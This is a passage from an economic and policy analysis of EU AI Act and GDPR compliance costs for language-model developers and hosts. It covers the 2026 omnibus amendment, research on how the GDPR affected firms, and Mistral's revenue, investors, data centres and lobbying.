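The table leaves out the cost of delay, which could exceed all the costs it lists. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, each month that paperwork holds up its release costs €500,000 in revenue. A developer that writes the documentation during training loses little time. One that starts after the model is finished, or waits for a lawyer's opinion on an unclear article, may lose more revenue in a month of delay than it spends on the below-threshold duties in three years.

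Few developers that can afford the training run would have reason to shrink a model to stay under the threshold. In the budget, crossing it adds €950,000 in the first year and €730,000 in later years, while computing for the training run would cost about €14 million. A better model would have to earn only an extra 5% to 7% of that computing cost to justify the duties. Companies just under the threshold may still hesitate, since the duties also bring extra attention from the AI Office.

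### What the omnibus changed

The European Parliament's research service says the amendment was adopted on 29 May 2026, but the text in the Official Journal, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), records the Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's on 29 June. The two institutions signed the amendment on 8 July, the Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied.

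Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog, that the omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the omnibus left those demands in place.

For businesses built on language models, she is mostly right. The omnibus did not change Articles 51, 53 or 55, so model developers have the same duties as before. A provider of ranking software must still meet all the main requirements, but has sixteen more months to do so. In the budget above, the postponement gives the developer a one-time saving of about €240,000 in running costs for its own high-risk product. From December 2027, its yearly costs are the same as they would have been under the original deadline.

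Some duties grew. The supply-chain rules became more specific and now carry fines. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers general image generators whose makers have not taken reasonable precautions. This standard is harder to meet for developers that publish their models' weights, because they lose control of them.

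ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, written by the policy professor Philip Haynes for a research project on AI, presents the omnibus as a real shift towards business. Smaller companies may use simplified documentation, and companies can scale their quality management systems to their size. Firms must support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to guarantee any level of it. Requirements may no longer apply where product safety law already offers equal protection. Haynes also reports that some civil society organisations attacked the changes as a retreat from hard-won rights.

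Much of that relief goes to manufacturers. The omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main rules and narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps makers of industrial robots but not chatbot companies. Sellers of language-model products benefit from shorter forms and from a rule that makes the AI Office the only supervisor for most systems they build on their own models. A national authority normally supervises start-ups that build on someone else's model.

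The extra time was also useful in itself, because companies could not yet know how to comply. European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, when the others were still in development. A provider that had finished its paperwork by August 2026 would have had to guess at the details and perhaps redo the work. If the remaining standards are late, companies will be in the same position in December 2027.

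The new dates also benefit companies that sell early. A high-risk system that is on the market before the rules apply is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could launch its ranking software in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years if the software rarely changes. But a product built on a language model may need a new model every few months to stay competitive, and each replacement could count as a significant change. To keep the exemption, the provider would have to keep using the same model, which is easiest with open weights and a host that agrees to keep the old version running.

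## Why the same rules weigh more on smaller companies

The mid-sized developer in the AI Act budget above would spend less than 2% of its revenue on the model duties. A smaller developer would spend a larger share, because most of the work doesn't depend on sales. A copyright policy takes about as long to write for ten customers as for ten thousand. Other costs do grow with sales, such as answering customers' security questionnaires. Taken together,

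compliance cost as a share of revenue = F ÷ R + v

where F is the fixed yearly cost, R is yearly revenue, and v is the cost that grows with sales, as a fraction of revenue.

Suppose the developer of a large model has fixed costs of €5 million a year and v is 0.5%. The fixed costs are several times the earlier budget because they also cover the GDPR, security certificates and lawyers in several countries.

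| Yearly revenue | Fixed cost as a share | Total share | Highest AI Act fine for a model developer, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | 10% | 10.5% | 30% |
| €500 million | 1% | 1.5% | 3% |
| €50 billion | 0.01% | 0.51% | 3% |

To recover these costs, the smallest developer would have to raise its prices by about 10.6%, even if it lost no customers. That is roughly the surcharge that customers now pay for European processing. If both companies had a 20% profit margin before these costs, the smallest would lose more than half of its profit and the largest about a fortieth.

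The fines can also weigh more on smaller companies because the maximum for each cannot fall below a fixed amount in euros. The highest GDPR fine is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is more, so for the smallest developer it could reach 40% of a year's revenue. Authorities must keep fines proportionate and are unlikely to go that far, but a cautious lender may still ask about the maximum.

In practice F also grows with size, though more slowly than revenue. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys that put the cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. If the large company has a thousand times the revenue, the share it spends on compliance is about 24 times smaller, rather than the thousand times smaller it would be if F were fixed.

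### Starting at home or abroad

Two hypothetical language model companies, one in Lille and one in Austin, each have revenue of €50 million, and complying with EU rules would cost either of them €5 million a year. The Lille company's first customers are in the EU, so it pays 10% of its revenue from the start. The Austin company can choose to sell only in the US until its revenue reaches €500 million, when the same €5 million would be 1% of its revenue.

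Selling in Europe is no cheaper for the Austin company. If its first European sales come to €50 million, it still spends a tenth of them on compliance. Its advantage is that it can choose when to enter, pay for compliance with profits earned elsewhere, and stay out if European sales look too small to cover the cost. The Lille company could also start in the United States, but the GDPR would still apply to it there.

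After the GDPR took effect, several American news sites blocked European readers. In *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act*, Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues (2025) describe a similar reaction to the AI Act, with companies considering offering a restricted product in the EU and a less restricted one elsewhere.

While the Austin company waits, the Lille company has one fewer competitor at home. The benefit is limited because its main competitors are large companies such as OpenAI and Google, which already sell in Europe and can spread the cost of compliance over worldwide sales, as in the last row of the table.

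### Relief for small companies

Several rules reduce the fixed compliance cost, F, for small companies. The AI Act's computing threshold spares most small developers €950,000 of the €1.16 million first-year cost in the earlier budget, and the open-weight exemption saves some of them a little more. A host that runs other companies' models unchanged has hardly any of these duties. A host with €50 million in revenue and a fixed compliance cost of €500,000 would spend 1% of its revenue on that cost, the same share as a developer ten times its size.

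Governments also offer direct help. Byrne and colleagues list advice centres, access to public supercomputers, and regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under an authority's supervision before launch. This help is most useful to a start-up with a high-risk product, because the supervisor can tell it early which duties apply.

The GDPR offers smaller companies less relief. It excuses organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping full records of their processing, but not if they process personal data regularly, as a host does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the GDPR's approach unfavourably with India's data protection law, which reserves the heaviest duties for the largest processors.

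Some small companies lower their costs by breaking the rules. *Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025), which draws on interviews with experts from companies of different sizes, reports that smaller firms often fail to comply and receive less scrutiny, while larger competitors bear the full cost. Amazon paid for the paper and benefits from that conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible for a web shop that no authority will ever inspect. A company that hosts language models is less likely to go unnoticed, because customers like the Leipzig insurer must vet it before they sign.

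### Costs and profits after the GDPR

Demirer and colleagues measured the GDPR's effect on companies' data storage and computing, using a large cloud company's monthly records of tens of thousands of customers from 2015 to 2021. They compared companies operating only in the EU with similar American companies in the same industries. Two years after the law took effect, the European companies' data storage had fallen by about 26% relative to the American ones, and their use of computing by about 15%.

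They then estimated how much the cost of data would have to rise to produce such a change. Companies can't easily replace data with computing. If data become 10% more expensive relative to computing, companies use only 3% to 4% less data for each unit of computing. The observed changes matched a 22% rise in the cost of data on average, and 28% for software companies.

That increase adds little to companies' total costs, because data account for only 23% of their spending on data and computing, and both are a small part of their costs. Total variable production costs rose by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing, or €18.1 billion a year for all EU companies in those industries. The software figure is close to the 0.5% assumed for v above. Larger companies had smaller increases in the cost of data.

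The estimate excludes multinationals and any effect on innovation. It also covers only one cloud company's customers, although the results hardly changed when the researchers left out those that also used other clouds. For a European host, the fall in computing may matter more than the rise in costs, because European customers bought less of what hosts sell. The effect is probably smaller for language models, because the cost of data rose least for companies that use a lot of computing.

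In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) studied the accounts of about 277,000 patent-holding companies in 31 countries from 2011 to 2020. They measured exposure to the GDPR by the share of an industry's output that goes to European consumers, and compared more and less exposed companies before and after 2018. Exposed technology companies lost 2.1% of their profits, while their sales did not measurably change. One-off expenses and wage bills rose. The loss was no longer statistically significant from 2019 on, which suggests that much of it came from the one-time work of adapting to the law.

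Tech Monitor reported a far higher early estimate, an 8.1% fall in profit for the average affected company. In the published paper, the average effect across all industries is too small to distinguish from zero.

The main sample leaves out EU companies, so the 2.1% mostly reflects what the law cost foreign sellers like the Austin company. Frey and Presidente report similar results when they include European firms, but they warn against treating the link as causal. Small companies did worse than large ones when size was measured by employees or assets, but there was no difference when it was measured by sales. The database also contains few small companies, so it is poorly suited to detecting the effect.

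Decarolis and Firullo's experts instead described working out what the law requires as the largest and most persistent expense. Both accounts may be true. A yearly legal bill of €200,000 would be too small to notice in the finances of the large companies that make up Frey and Presidente's database, but it would be 10% of revenue for a start-up with sales of €2 million.

### Apps, investment and market concentration

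Higher costs can also keep companies from starting. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47%. Using a model of how people choose apps and when developers launch them, the paper estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

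The researchers had no control group, because the law covers every app Europeans use, whatever country it comes from. In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) blamed Google for the disappearance of apps from its store. In December 2017 Google had announced it would require apps to support recent versions of Android, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, about two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop.

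The Oxford objection is convincing for the apps that disappeared, since nobody can separate the effect of Google's purge from that of the law without Google's own records. It is weaker for new apps, because the number that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. A purge of neglected apps would not explain that, though Google also changed its review and search systems around then. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. Those answers suggest that the law had a real effect, but one much smaller than a third.

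The number of monthly venture deals in the EU also fell after the GDPR took effect, by 26.1% relative to the United States. This figure comes from Jia, Jin and Wagman's comparison of venture investment in the EU and elsewhere between January 2014 and April 2019, reported in INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for companies that rely heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. It was smaller for companies that sell to businesses than for those that sell to consumers.

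A fall relative to the United States could also reflect a boom there, but the comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. A bigger limitation is that the data end within a year of the law taking effect, when investors knew least about how strictly authorities would apply it.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compares industries that depend more and less on data, in Europe and the United States, from 2014 to 2019. In the European industries that depend more on data, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. American investors also led fewer rounds. This matters for language models because a developer that needs hundreds of millions of euros will often have to raise some of it in the United States.

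Even so, the GDPR explains little of the funding gap between the EU and the United States. Byrne and colleagues put venture investment in AI start-ups in 2023 at $8 billion in the EU and $68 billion in the United States. If the GDPR had reduced the EU figure by 26%, investment without the law would have been about $10.8 billion, still less than a sixth of the US total.

Customers' choices can also favour large companies. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked which outside services, such as advertising and visitor statistics, more than 27,000 websites used during 2018. They visited the sites as if from France. A week after the GDPR began to apply, the sites used 15% fewer outside services. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, mainly benefiting Google and Facebook. The shift was the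 same whether or not a site asked visitors for consent, so it came from the websites' own decisions.

By the end of the year both changes had disappeared overall. Some of the effect remained only in advertising, which had 6% fewer services and was 6.3% more concentrated than before the law. Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices. The market had also been growing for years, so part of the recovery may be ordinary growth. Regulators issued few fines in 2018 and no large ones over cookies until December 2020, which gave sites little reason to keep their lists of services short.

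*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the costs were modest, but that the finding that they weighed more heavily on small firms is robust. The studies fairly consistently show this heavier burden, but its size is much less certain because Frey and Presidente's data gave mixed results and the smaller web suppliers recovered quickly. Johnson's (2023) review of this literature, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, likewise reports harm to firms in most but not all studies, and notes how hard it is to find companies that the law did not affect.

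### What carries over to language models

Most of these studies concern consumer data and advertising, while European hosts sell mainly to businesses. Apps that earn money from targeted advertisements lost revenue when users could refuse tracking, but a host that charges per token doesn't depend on tracking anyone. Frey and Presidente left sales between businesses out of their measure of exposure, reasoning that the GDPR hardly affects them. That assumption is too strong for a host that processes medical letters, but investment fell less in business-facing companies, which supports the view that the GDPR affects them less.

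The GDPR also makes a European location worth paying for, as the Leipzig insurer's calculation showed. European hosts gain from this in a way app developers never did. None of these studies measures that gain, because a web shop's customers don't ask where its servers are.

The preference for familiar suppliers probably carries over to language models, and may be stronger there. At the prices given earlier, the Leipzig insurer would spend about $1,900 a year on GLM-5.2 from Mistral's European endpoint. If a lawyer needs a week to vet a new supplier, that week costs more than the tokens. Staying with Microsoft, whose contract the insurer has already checked, costs nothing extra. The customer's compliance work is thus another fixed cost that favours large suppliers, and a small host has to persuade each new customer to take it on. The proposed public register of cloud services could reduce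 that work.

The investment results apply more to developers than to hosts, because a host can start with a few rented machines, while a developer has to raise money for training before it has any revenue. Investors in 2018 were unsure how authorities would apply the GDPR, and investors in 2026 have similar doubts about training on personal data.

### Early evidence on the AI Act

There is far less evidence on the AI Act because its main duties are recent. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) uses data on 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to compare patenting before and after the GDPR, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme) and the AI Act. It finds no absolute fall in EU applications after any of the three, and the EU did better than the United States in AI and green technology. It attributes only about 2% of the gap between EU and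 US research spending, as a share of GDP, to the strictness of regulation.

These results are good evidence against the claim that EU rules stop European research. They are weaker evidence about small companies, which file few patents, and about language models, whose developers often keep their methods secret instead of patenting them. The patent data date from February 2026, so they show almost nothing about the period since August 2025, when the model duties began.

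In a survey of small companies reported in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, mostly on data handling and safety checks, and 60% had not. The answers don't separate the effects of the AI Act from those of the GDPR, and customers may have been better off without some of the removed features. Still, product changes at a third of small companies would cost more than the paperwork in the AI Act budget, which doesn't include lost features.

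### The case that strict rules help

Supporters of strict rules argue that European companies gain from them in the long run. Their argument has four steps:

1. Strict rules make customers trust AI products, so they buy more.
2. Strict rules force companies to build better products.
3. Other countries copy the rules, so a product built for the EU is ready for those markets.
4. The companies that adapt first therefore win customers at home and abroad.

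Europeans are wary of AI, and Byrne and colleagues expect the Act's transparency rules to reassure them, but offer no sales figures to support this. The best evidence that clear rules attract investment comes from another industry. Soares (2026) compared European cryptocurrency companies, which came under a new EU law, with companies in California, Hong Kong and Singapore, and found that the law raised the European companies' quarterly venture funding by 7% to 9%. Late-stage funding rose by 14% to 17%, while early-stage funding did not change significantly.

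Cryptocurrency had a worse reputation than AI, so its companies had more trust to gain. The early-stage result is also unfavorable for small developers, because it suggests that investors rewarded companies that were already established. Even if the AI Act does increase trust, American suppliers that comply with it would benefit too, so the market would grow without European companies gaining a bigger share.

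The claim about better products is known as the Porter hypothesis, after the Harvard professor Michael Porter, who argued that well-designed regulation can lead companies to innovations that partly or fully offset its cost. Tomić and Dragičević distinguish a weak version, that regulation causes innovation, from a strong one, that the innovation also makes companies more competitive. Research in other fields gives the weak version some support, but economists still dispute the strong one.

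The GDPR fits that division well. Frey and Presidente found that patenting accelerated in technologies related to the law. Tomić and Dragičević found that European privacy patents fell relative to other regions but that the number of high-quality ones rose. Apps also collected less personal data after the GDPR, although that trend had begun earlier. These are signs of innovation, but profits fell in the same period at technology companies exposed to the law, so the innovation did not quickly pay for itself. Tomić and Dragičević think regulation works better with public investment, which the Green Deal included and the GDPR lacked.

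Some of the products that the GDPR encouraged came from American companies. Microsoft created its EU data boundary and OpenAI its European region to meet European customers' demands, and these products now compete with those of European hosts.

**The Brussels effect** is the tendency of EU rules to become standards elsewhere, either because governments copy them or because companies apply them worldwide when making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Johnson and colleagues describe the GDPR as a model for laws in Brazil, Japan, South Korea and several American states. A European company that already met the GDPR had less to change to comply with those laws.

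The AI Act has spread less so far. According to Semafor, the United States has no comparable federal law, although some states have passed their own rules. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, warns that postponing key parts of the Act weakens its influence abroad. That seems right, since other governments have little reason to copy rules that the EU itself has delayed.

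Companies also have less reason to apply the Act worldwide than its supporters hope. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, so a developer may well follow the copyright rules for every customer. But it can easily keep a feature or a whole product out of Europe, as Meta did with Llama 4. Rules on how developers train a model are therefore more likely to spread than rules on how companies use it.

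Byrne and colleagues claim that early exposure to the AI Act gives European firms a "first-mover" advantage as suppliers of responsible AI. But they also call the commercial outcome uncertain, expect compliance costs to fall hardest on small firms, and acknowledge that no independent data exist on the growth of trustworthy AI as a separate market. Staff of DFKI, the German research centre for AI, were among the many contributors to the analysis, and the Big Data Value Association, a group of industry and research organisations, published it.

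A company can gain from complying first only if its rivals comply later, and OpenAI, Google and Mistral all faced the same compliance date in the EU. An American developer that sells in Europe has done the same work as its French competitor and can use it in any country that later adopts similar rules. The French company would have a head start only over developers that have stayed out of Europe, such as the one in Austin.

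Adapting early can also be a mistake, as it was for companies that paid to have high-risk products ready by August 2026 before the omnibus postponed the rules.

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund study, tests the claim most directly. It examines share prices around the Commission's proposal of the Act in April 2021. Companies with a deeper presence in the EU that were also hiring AI staff faster earned higher returns. Investors apparently expected such companies to cope better with the law or to benefit from it. But companies with a deep presence in the EU need not be European-owned, and the proposal did not yet contain the duties for general-purpose models. The study also covers only companies with traded shares, which excludes most start-ups.

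Companies that sell compliance services may benefit most clearly from new rules. Websites' use of privacy services more than doubled in 2018 while their use of other services fell. The AI Act could similarly increase demand for European firms that test models for bias or write technical documentation. But the fees these firms charge are part of F for the developers and hosts that hire them.

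## What European developers sell, and to whom

Mistral has by far the largest language model business of any European developer, so its sales are the best available evidence of whether the two laws help or hinder European developers. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described that business under oath on 12 May 2026 to the French parliamentary inquiry that also questioned Microsoft, Google and AWS (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

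### Mistral's customers

Mistral's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was more than $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to The Decoder, citing the Financial Times. The company aimed to reach $1 billion by the end of 2026. In September Mensch said it would beat that target if current trends held, but he gave no updated figure (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral*).

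Mensch told the inquiry that about 30% of revenue came from France and 75% from Europe as a whole. That leaves about 45% for the rest of Europe and 25% for other regions, mainly the United States and Asia. In February the European share had been about 60%. A few large European contracts could explain the difference, or the two figures may cover different periods.

Mistral sells mostly to very large organisations. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* reports more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML and the bank HSBC. In February it had just over 100, so the average large customer was spending at most about $4 million a year. The Leipzig insurer would spend about $1,900 on tokens, and Mistral would need some 200,000 such customers to reach $400 million in revenue. The calculations that favour a European host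 for a small, cautious customer therefore explain little of Mistral's revenue.

Large customers buy in two ways. Some send requests to models that Mistral hosts and pay per token. Others pay for their own hardware, have Mistral install its software on it, and pay Mistral a licence fee plus the cost of adapting the models to their work. Mensch did not say how much revenue comes from each. TIME (2026) describes the second option as appealing to companies and governments that don't want sensitive data to leave their premises.

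Installing a model on the customer's own servers removes nearly all the questions about data transfers, as it did for the hospital with its own server room. But a customer who does this isn't buying European hosting, and could install a Chinese open-weight model instead without paying its developer. Cornelißen considers the Chinese laboratories Mistral's real competitors for this reason. Mensch answers that nobody knows whether those laboratories will still maintain their models in a few years, or whether export restrictions will interfere. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a company that builds a model into a factory for five years does need to consider both risks.

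Public bodies provide about 20% of Mistral's software revenue, and French bodies account for half of that. Mensch said that Mistral worked throughout Luxembourg's central government but not on that scale in French ministries, although it worked a great deal with French regional bodies and the armed forces. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement to run Mistral's models on national infrastructure.

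Some of the industrial business may be less solid than the customer list implies. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* noted in May 2026 that there were still few concrete contracts behind the announcements.

Mistral also spends far more than it earns from these customers, and investors cover the difference. Mensch estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $10 billion a year and can bring in $20 billion, a gross margin of 50%. Mistral is spending about €1 billion on research and development in 2026. At that margin, it would need €2 billion in annual sales, about twice its target, to pay for research alone. Licences to run models on customers' own machines probably have a higher margin, which would lower that figure somewhat.

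### Investors, data centres and the Microsoft agreement

On 8 September 2026 Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (Euronews, 2026) reports that this nearly doubled its valuation, and that Mistral calls the round the largest ever by a European technology company.

South Korea's Samsung Electronics led Mistral's €3bn funding round. The Scaleup Europe Fund and the American investor PSG Equity were co-leads, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg joined as a new shareholder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, describes the Scaleup fund as the European Commission's, although the Swedish firm EQT manages it and it also has private investors. The Commission supervises Mistral through the AI Office, can buy its services through the Proximus contract, and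 has money in a fund that owns part of it. This would put the Commission in an awkward position whether or not it investigated Mistral.

Foreign investors could limit what Mistral may sell to governments. If Mistral wanted the SecNumCloud qualification for its own cloud, non-European investors could hold no more than 39% of its shares in total. American venture capital firms held just under 30% in May, according to Mensch. The new investors bought at most 14% of the company, which would have reduced a 30% holding to about 26% and left 13 points for Samsung and all other non-European buyers. Their shares probably fit within that, because European funds bought part of the round, but another round like it could push non-European ownership over the limit.

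Mistral needs the money mainly for computers. Its site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, has 13,800 Nvidia processors and a capacity of 44 megawatts. Seven banks lent $830 million for the expansion, VentureBeat reports. Mistral has also announced a €1.2 billion investment in Sweden and plans an 80-megawatt site in France for 2027. It aims to have 200 megawatts by the end of that year, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres*, and one gigawatt by about 2030.

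At Mensch's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt over five years, 200 megawatts would cost about $10 billion. The September round raised about $3.4 billion, a third of that. Mistral therefore needs customers who promise to use its machines before it builds them, so that banks will lend the difference.

Its largest such customer is the American company Microsoft, which agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European computing capacity. *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* (Dastin) reports that Microsoft, already a shareholder, received no new stake. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) also jointly announced that two Mistral models will be available in Microsoft's AI services, that customers will be able to run Mistral's models on Microsoft software at sites with no outside connection, and that the companies have committed to a joint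 sales plan.

The announcement mentions thousands of Nvidia's latest processors but, as BTW Media points out, doesn't give the capacity in megawatts. BTW Media also describes Microsoft and Mistral as dependent on each other, because Microsoft rents Mistral's machines and controls important routes by which companies find Mistral's models. According to the announcement, Microsoft can use the capacity for its cloud and AI services generally, so some of the French machines may end up running American models.

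The agreement is still good for Mistral. A long contract with Microsoft gives a bank better security than a forecast of European demand, and it pays for machines that Mistral's own customers will share. In August Mistral introduced "European Compute Units", which it says pool long-term commitments from companies in the same way (Mistral, 2026). If they sell well, Mistral will depend less on Microsoft to expand.

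### Aleph Alpha and the public models

Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, Germany, once had similar ambitions. In 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding from backers including Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl supermarkets. Much of that was research money and future orders rather than payments for shares. In 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped trying to match the strongest general models and turned to PhariaAI, software that lets companies and public bodies run and control language models, including those of other developers. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that a European language model was not enough of a business by itself.

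Aleph Alpha was based in Germany, had German customers with strict privacy requirements, and was subject to the same laws as Mistral. It still could not earn enough from a general model to keep improving it. Customers could install a free open-weight model on their own servers and get the same privacy and usually better answers.

Governments pay for some European models directly. OpenEuroLLM, a group of about twenty universities, research centres and companies, began work in 2025 on open models for all the EU's official languages, with a budget of €37.4 million. Mistral spends about 27 times as much on research in one year. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL published Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. The training data excludes websites whose owners had objected to AI crawlers. Such models help researchers and speakers of smaller languages, and hosts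 can offer them without paying for a licence. They are evidence that a developer can follow European rules closely and still produce a working model, though not one that competes with the leading ones.

### Stated concern and actual spending

European buyers and their representatives often talk about control over data. Lennart Kuhn of the research centre DFKI thinks a company like Mistral can gain an advantage from data sovereignty, regulatory compliance, transparency and control over infrastructure (Kaufmann, 2026, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*). The GDPR and the AI Act are supposed to encourage these qualities.

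Spending only partly reflects this concern. Mensch told the inquiry that Europe imports 80% of its digital services from hyperscalers, and that the American share of cloud and AI is still growing. The Commission's estimate of European providers' share is consistent with this. Mensch saw signs of a reversal in AI but cited only Mistral's customers and growth as evidence.

In January 2026, Mensch said that 25% of Mistral's business was directly linked to sovereignty and strategic autonomy, according to Stellar Moments' *Arthur Mensch on Why AI's Real Value Lies in Customization, Not Models* (2026), a summary of his interview with Axios. At the February revenue figure, buyers therefore spend about $100 million a year with Mistral specifically for control. Mensch has little reason to understate the share, since sovereignty is Mistral's main selling point with governments and the press. The other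 three quarters of the business apparently has other causes, even though Mistral is the developer that European buyers would most naturally choose for control. A carmaker, for example, may want a model adapted to its engineering data, or a low price.

DFKI and Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, both argue that local buyers don't buy enough. DFKI lists stronger demand from European businesses and institutions among the four things Europe needs. Bitkom's head, Bernhard Rohleder, wants the government to act as an anchor customer, a large and reliable early buyer. Bitkom's members would be the suppliers, so its request is self-interested, but it still suggests that concern about American suppliers hasn't produced enough orders.

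The difference in quality probably explains much of the gap between concern and spending. The Decoder judged in July 2026 that Mistral could not compete with the best American models on raw performance. For the marketing firm in the earlier example, a weaker draft mattered more than any legal risk. A manager may sincerely say they prefer a European supplier and still renew the contract with Microsoft, because switching costs money.

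### What Mistral asks of lawmakers

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. The same month Mistral signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. These decisions are compatible, because a company that would like a law postponed can still want clear instructions in case it isn't. Signing also required little of Mistral that its larger customers weren't already demanding. The omnibus later postponed only the high-risk rules, which concern Mistral's customers more than Mistral itself.

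Mistral asks for simpler rules "without sacrificing underlying regulatory goals" in its policy playbook, *European AI: A playbook to own it*. The company wants the EU to remove or clarify overlaps between the GDPR, the AI Act and five other laws, use common templates for impact assessments, and create a single platform for reporting incidents. It also proposes that new rules apply only once the standards and guidelines explaining them exist. The high-risk rules could not have been due in August 2026 under that principle, because the standards were unfinished then.

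Mensch told the inquiry that the GDPR, copyright law and the AI Act all cover data available on the internet but set slightly different rules, so Mistral has to research each of them. He added that each of the 27 member states has its own authority to apply them.

Mistral also wants Europe's governments to buy European. The playbook calls for policies that raise demand for "homegrown AI". At the hearing, Mistral's head of public affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, supported European preference in public purchasing, though she called it imperfect. She asked for a strict definition of a sovereign cloud that would exclude a company with a legal entity in Europe if foreigners controlled it or American courts could reach its data.

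Mensch told the same hearing that regulating to defend European companies doesn't work. He said new rules raise costs that only large companies can bear, and American companies have more lobbyists in Brussels to shape them. A strict definition of sovereignty is also a new rule, and small European hosts would have to pay the auditors it requires too. His argument is stronger against general duties, which apply to every seller, than against purchasing conditions that exclude particular competitors. But a definition that bars any data within American reach could also exclude Mistral, which sells through Azure and runs a regional endpoint in the United States.

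### Did the laws or the politics bring the customers?

If the GDPR and the AI Act made buyers prefer European suppliers, demand for those suppliers should have risen when the laws took effect. If the cause was distrust of the United States, demand should have risen from early 2025, when President Trump returned to office and imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor.

| Period | Legal changes | Political changes | European suppliers |
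|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | GDPR applies from 2018; Privacy Shield falls in 2020 | – | Share of the EU cloud market falls from 29% to 15% |
| March 2024 – March 2025 | AI Act enters into force | Trump returns to office in January 2025 | Mistral's revenue grows 25-fold |
| February 2025 – February 2026 | Model duties begin in August 2025 | Sanctions; trade disputes | Mistral's revenue grows 20-fold |
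| From June 2026 | AI Office can enforce the model duties from August | American order cuts foreign access to two Anthropic models | Mistral's valuation nearly doubles in a year; no new revenue figure |

The GDPR clearly did not lead customers to leave American clouds. European providers lost almost half of their market share in the five years around its introduction, although their sales grew along with the whole market. They might have lost more share without the law.

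Mistral's figures are harder to interpret. Mensch told Fortune (2025) that revenue had grown 25-fold in the year to March 2025, nearly all of it before Trump took office. If revenue was then about $20 million a year, it had been about $800,000 twelve months before. Growth after relations worsened was no faster, at 20-fold. But companies normally slow down as they grow, and adding $380 million in a year is far harder than adding $19 million, so something probably gave Mistral extra help in 2025.

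Mistral's growth could have come from politics or from the general rush of companies into AI. Fortune credited an 18-month effort to win business customers, which would have worked in any political climate. Later in 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that revenue had tripled since the start of the year, mostly thanks to customers in Europe and outside the United States, according to The Decoder. Political distrust would produce this result, but a French company with a small American business would report much the same in an ordinary year.

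Sales outside the EU help separate the effect of regulation from buyers' wish for an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. Mensch has described a growing business in Singapore and Morocco, where buyers want such an alternative, and in August 2026 Mistral announced a partnership with the Saudi company HUMAIN. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gives a ministry in Singapore a reason to choose a French model. Inside the EU, the AI Act is also unlikely to explain demand for Mistral's models, because its rules for model providers apply to OpenAI too.

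In mid-June 2026, an American order gave European companies their clearest reason yet to buy European models. Anthropic announced that, on instructions from the US government, it would deny all foreign users access to its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. This cut off ordinary European companies, including any that met every GDPR requirement. The restriction did not last for the whole product line, since Amazon's customers in Frankfurt could use newer versions of both models by November.

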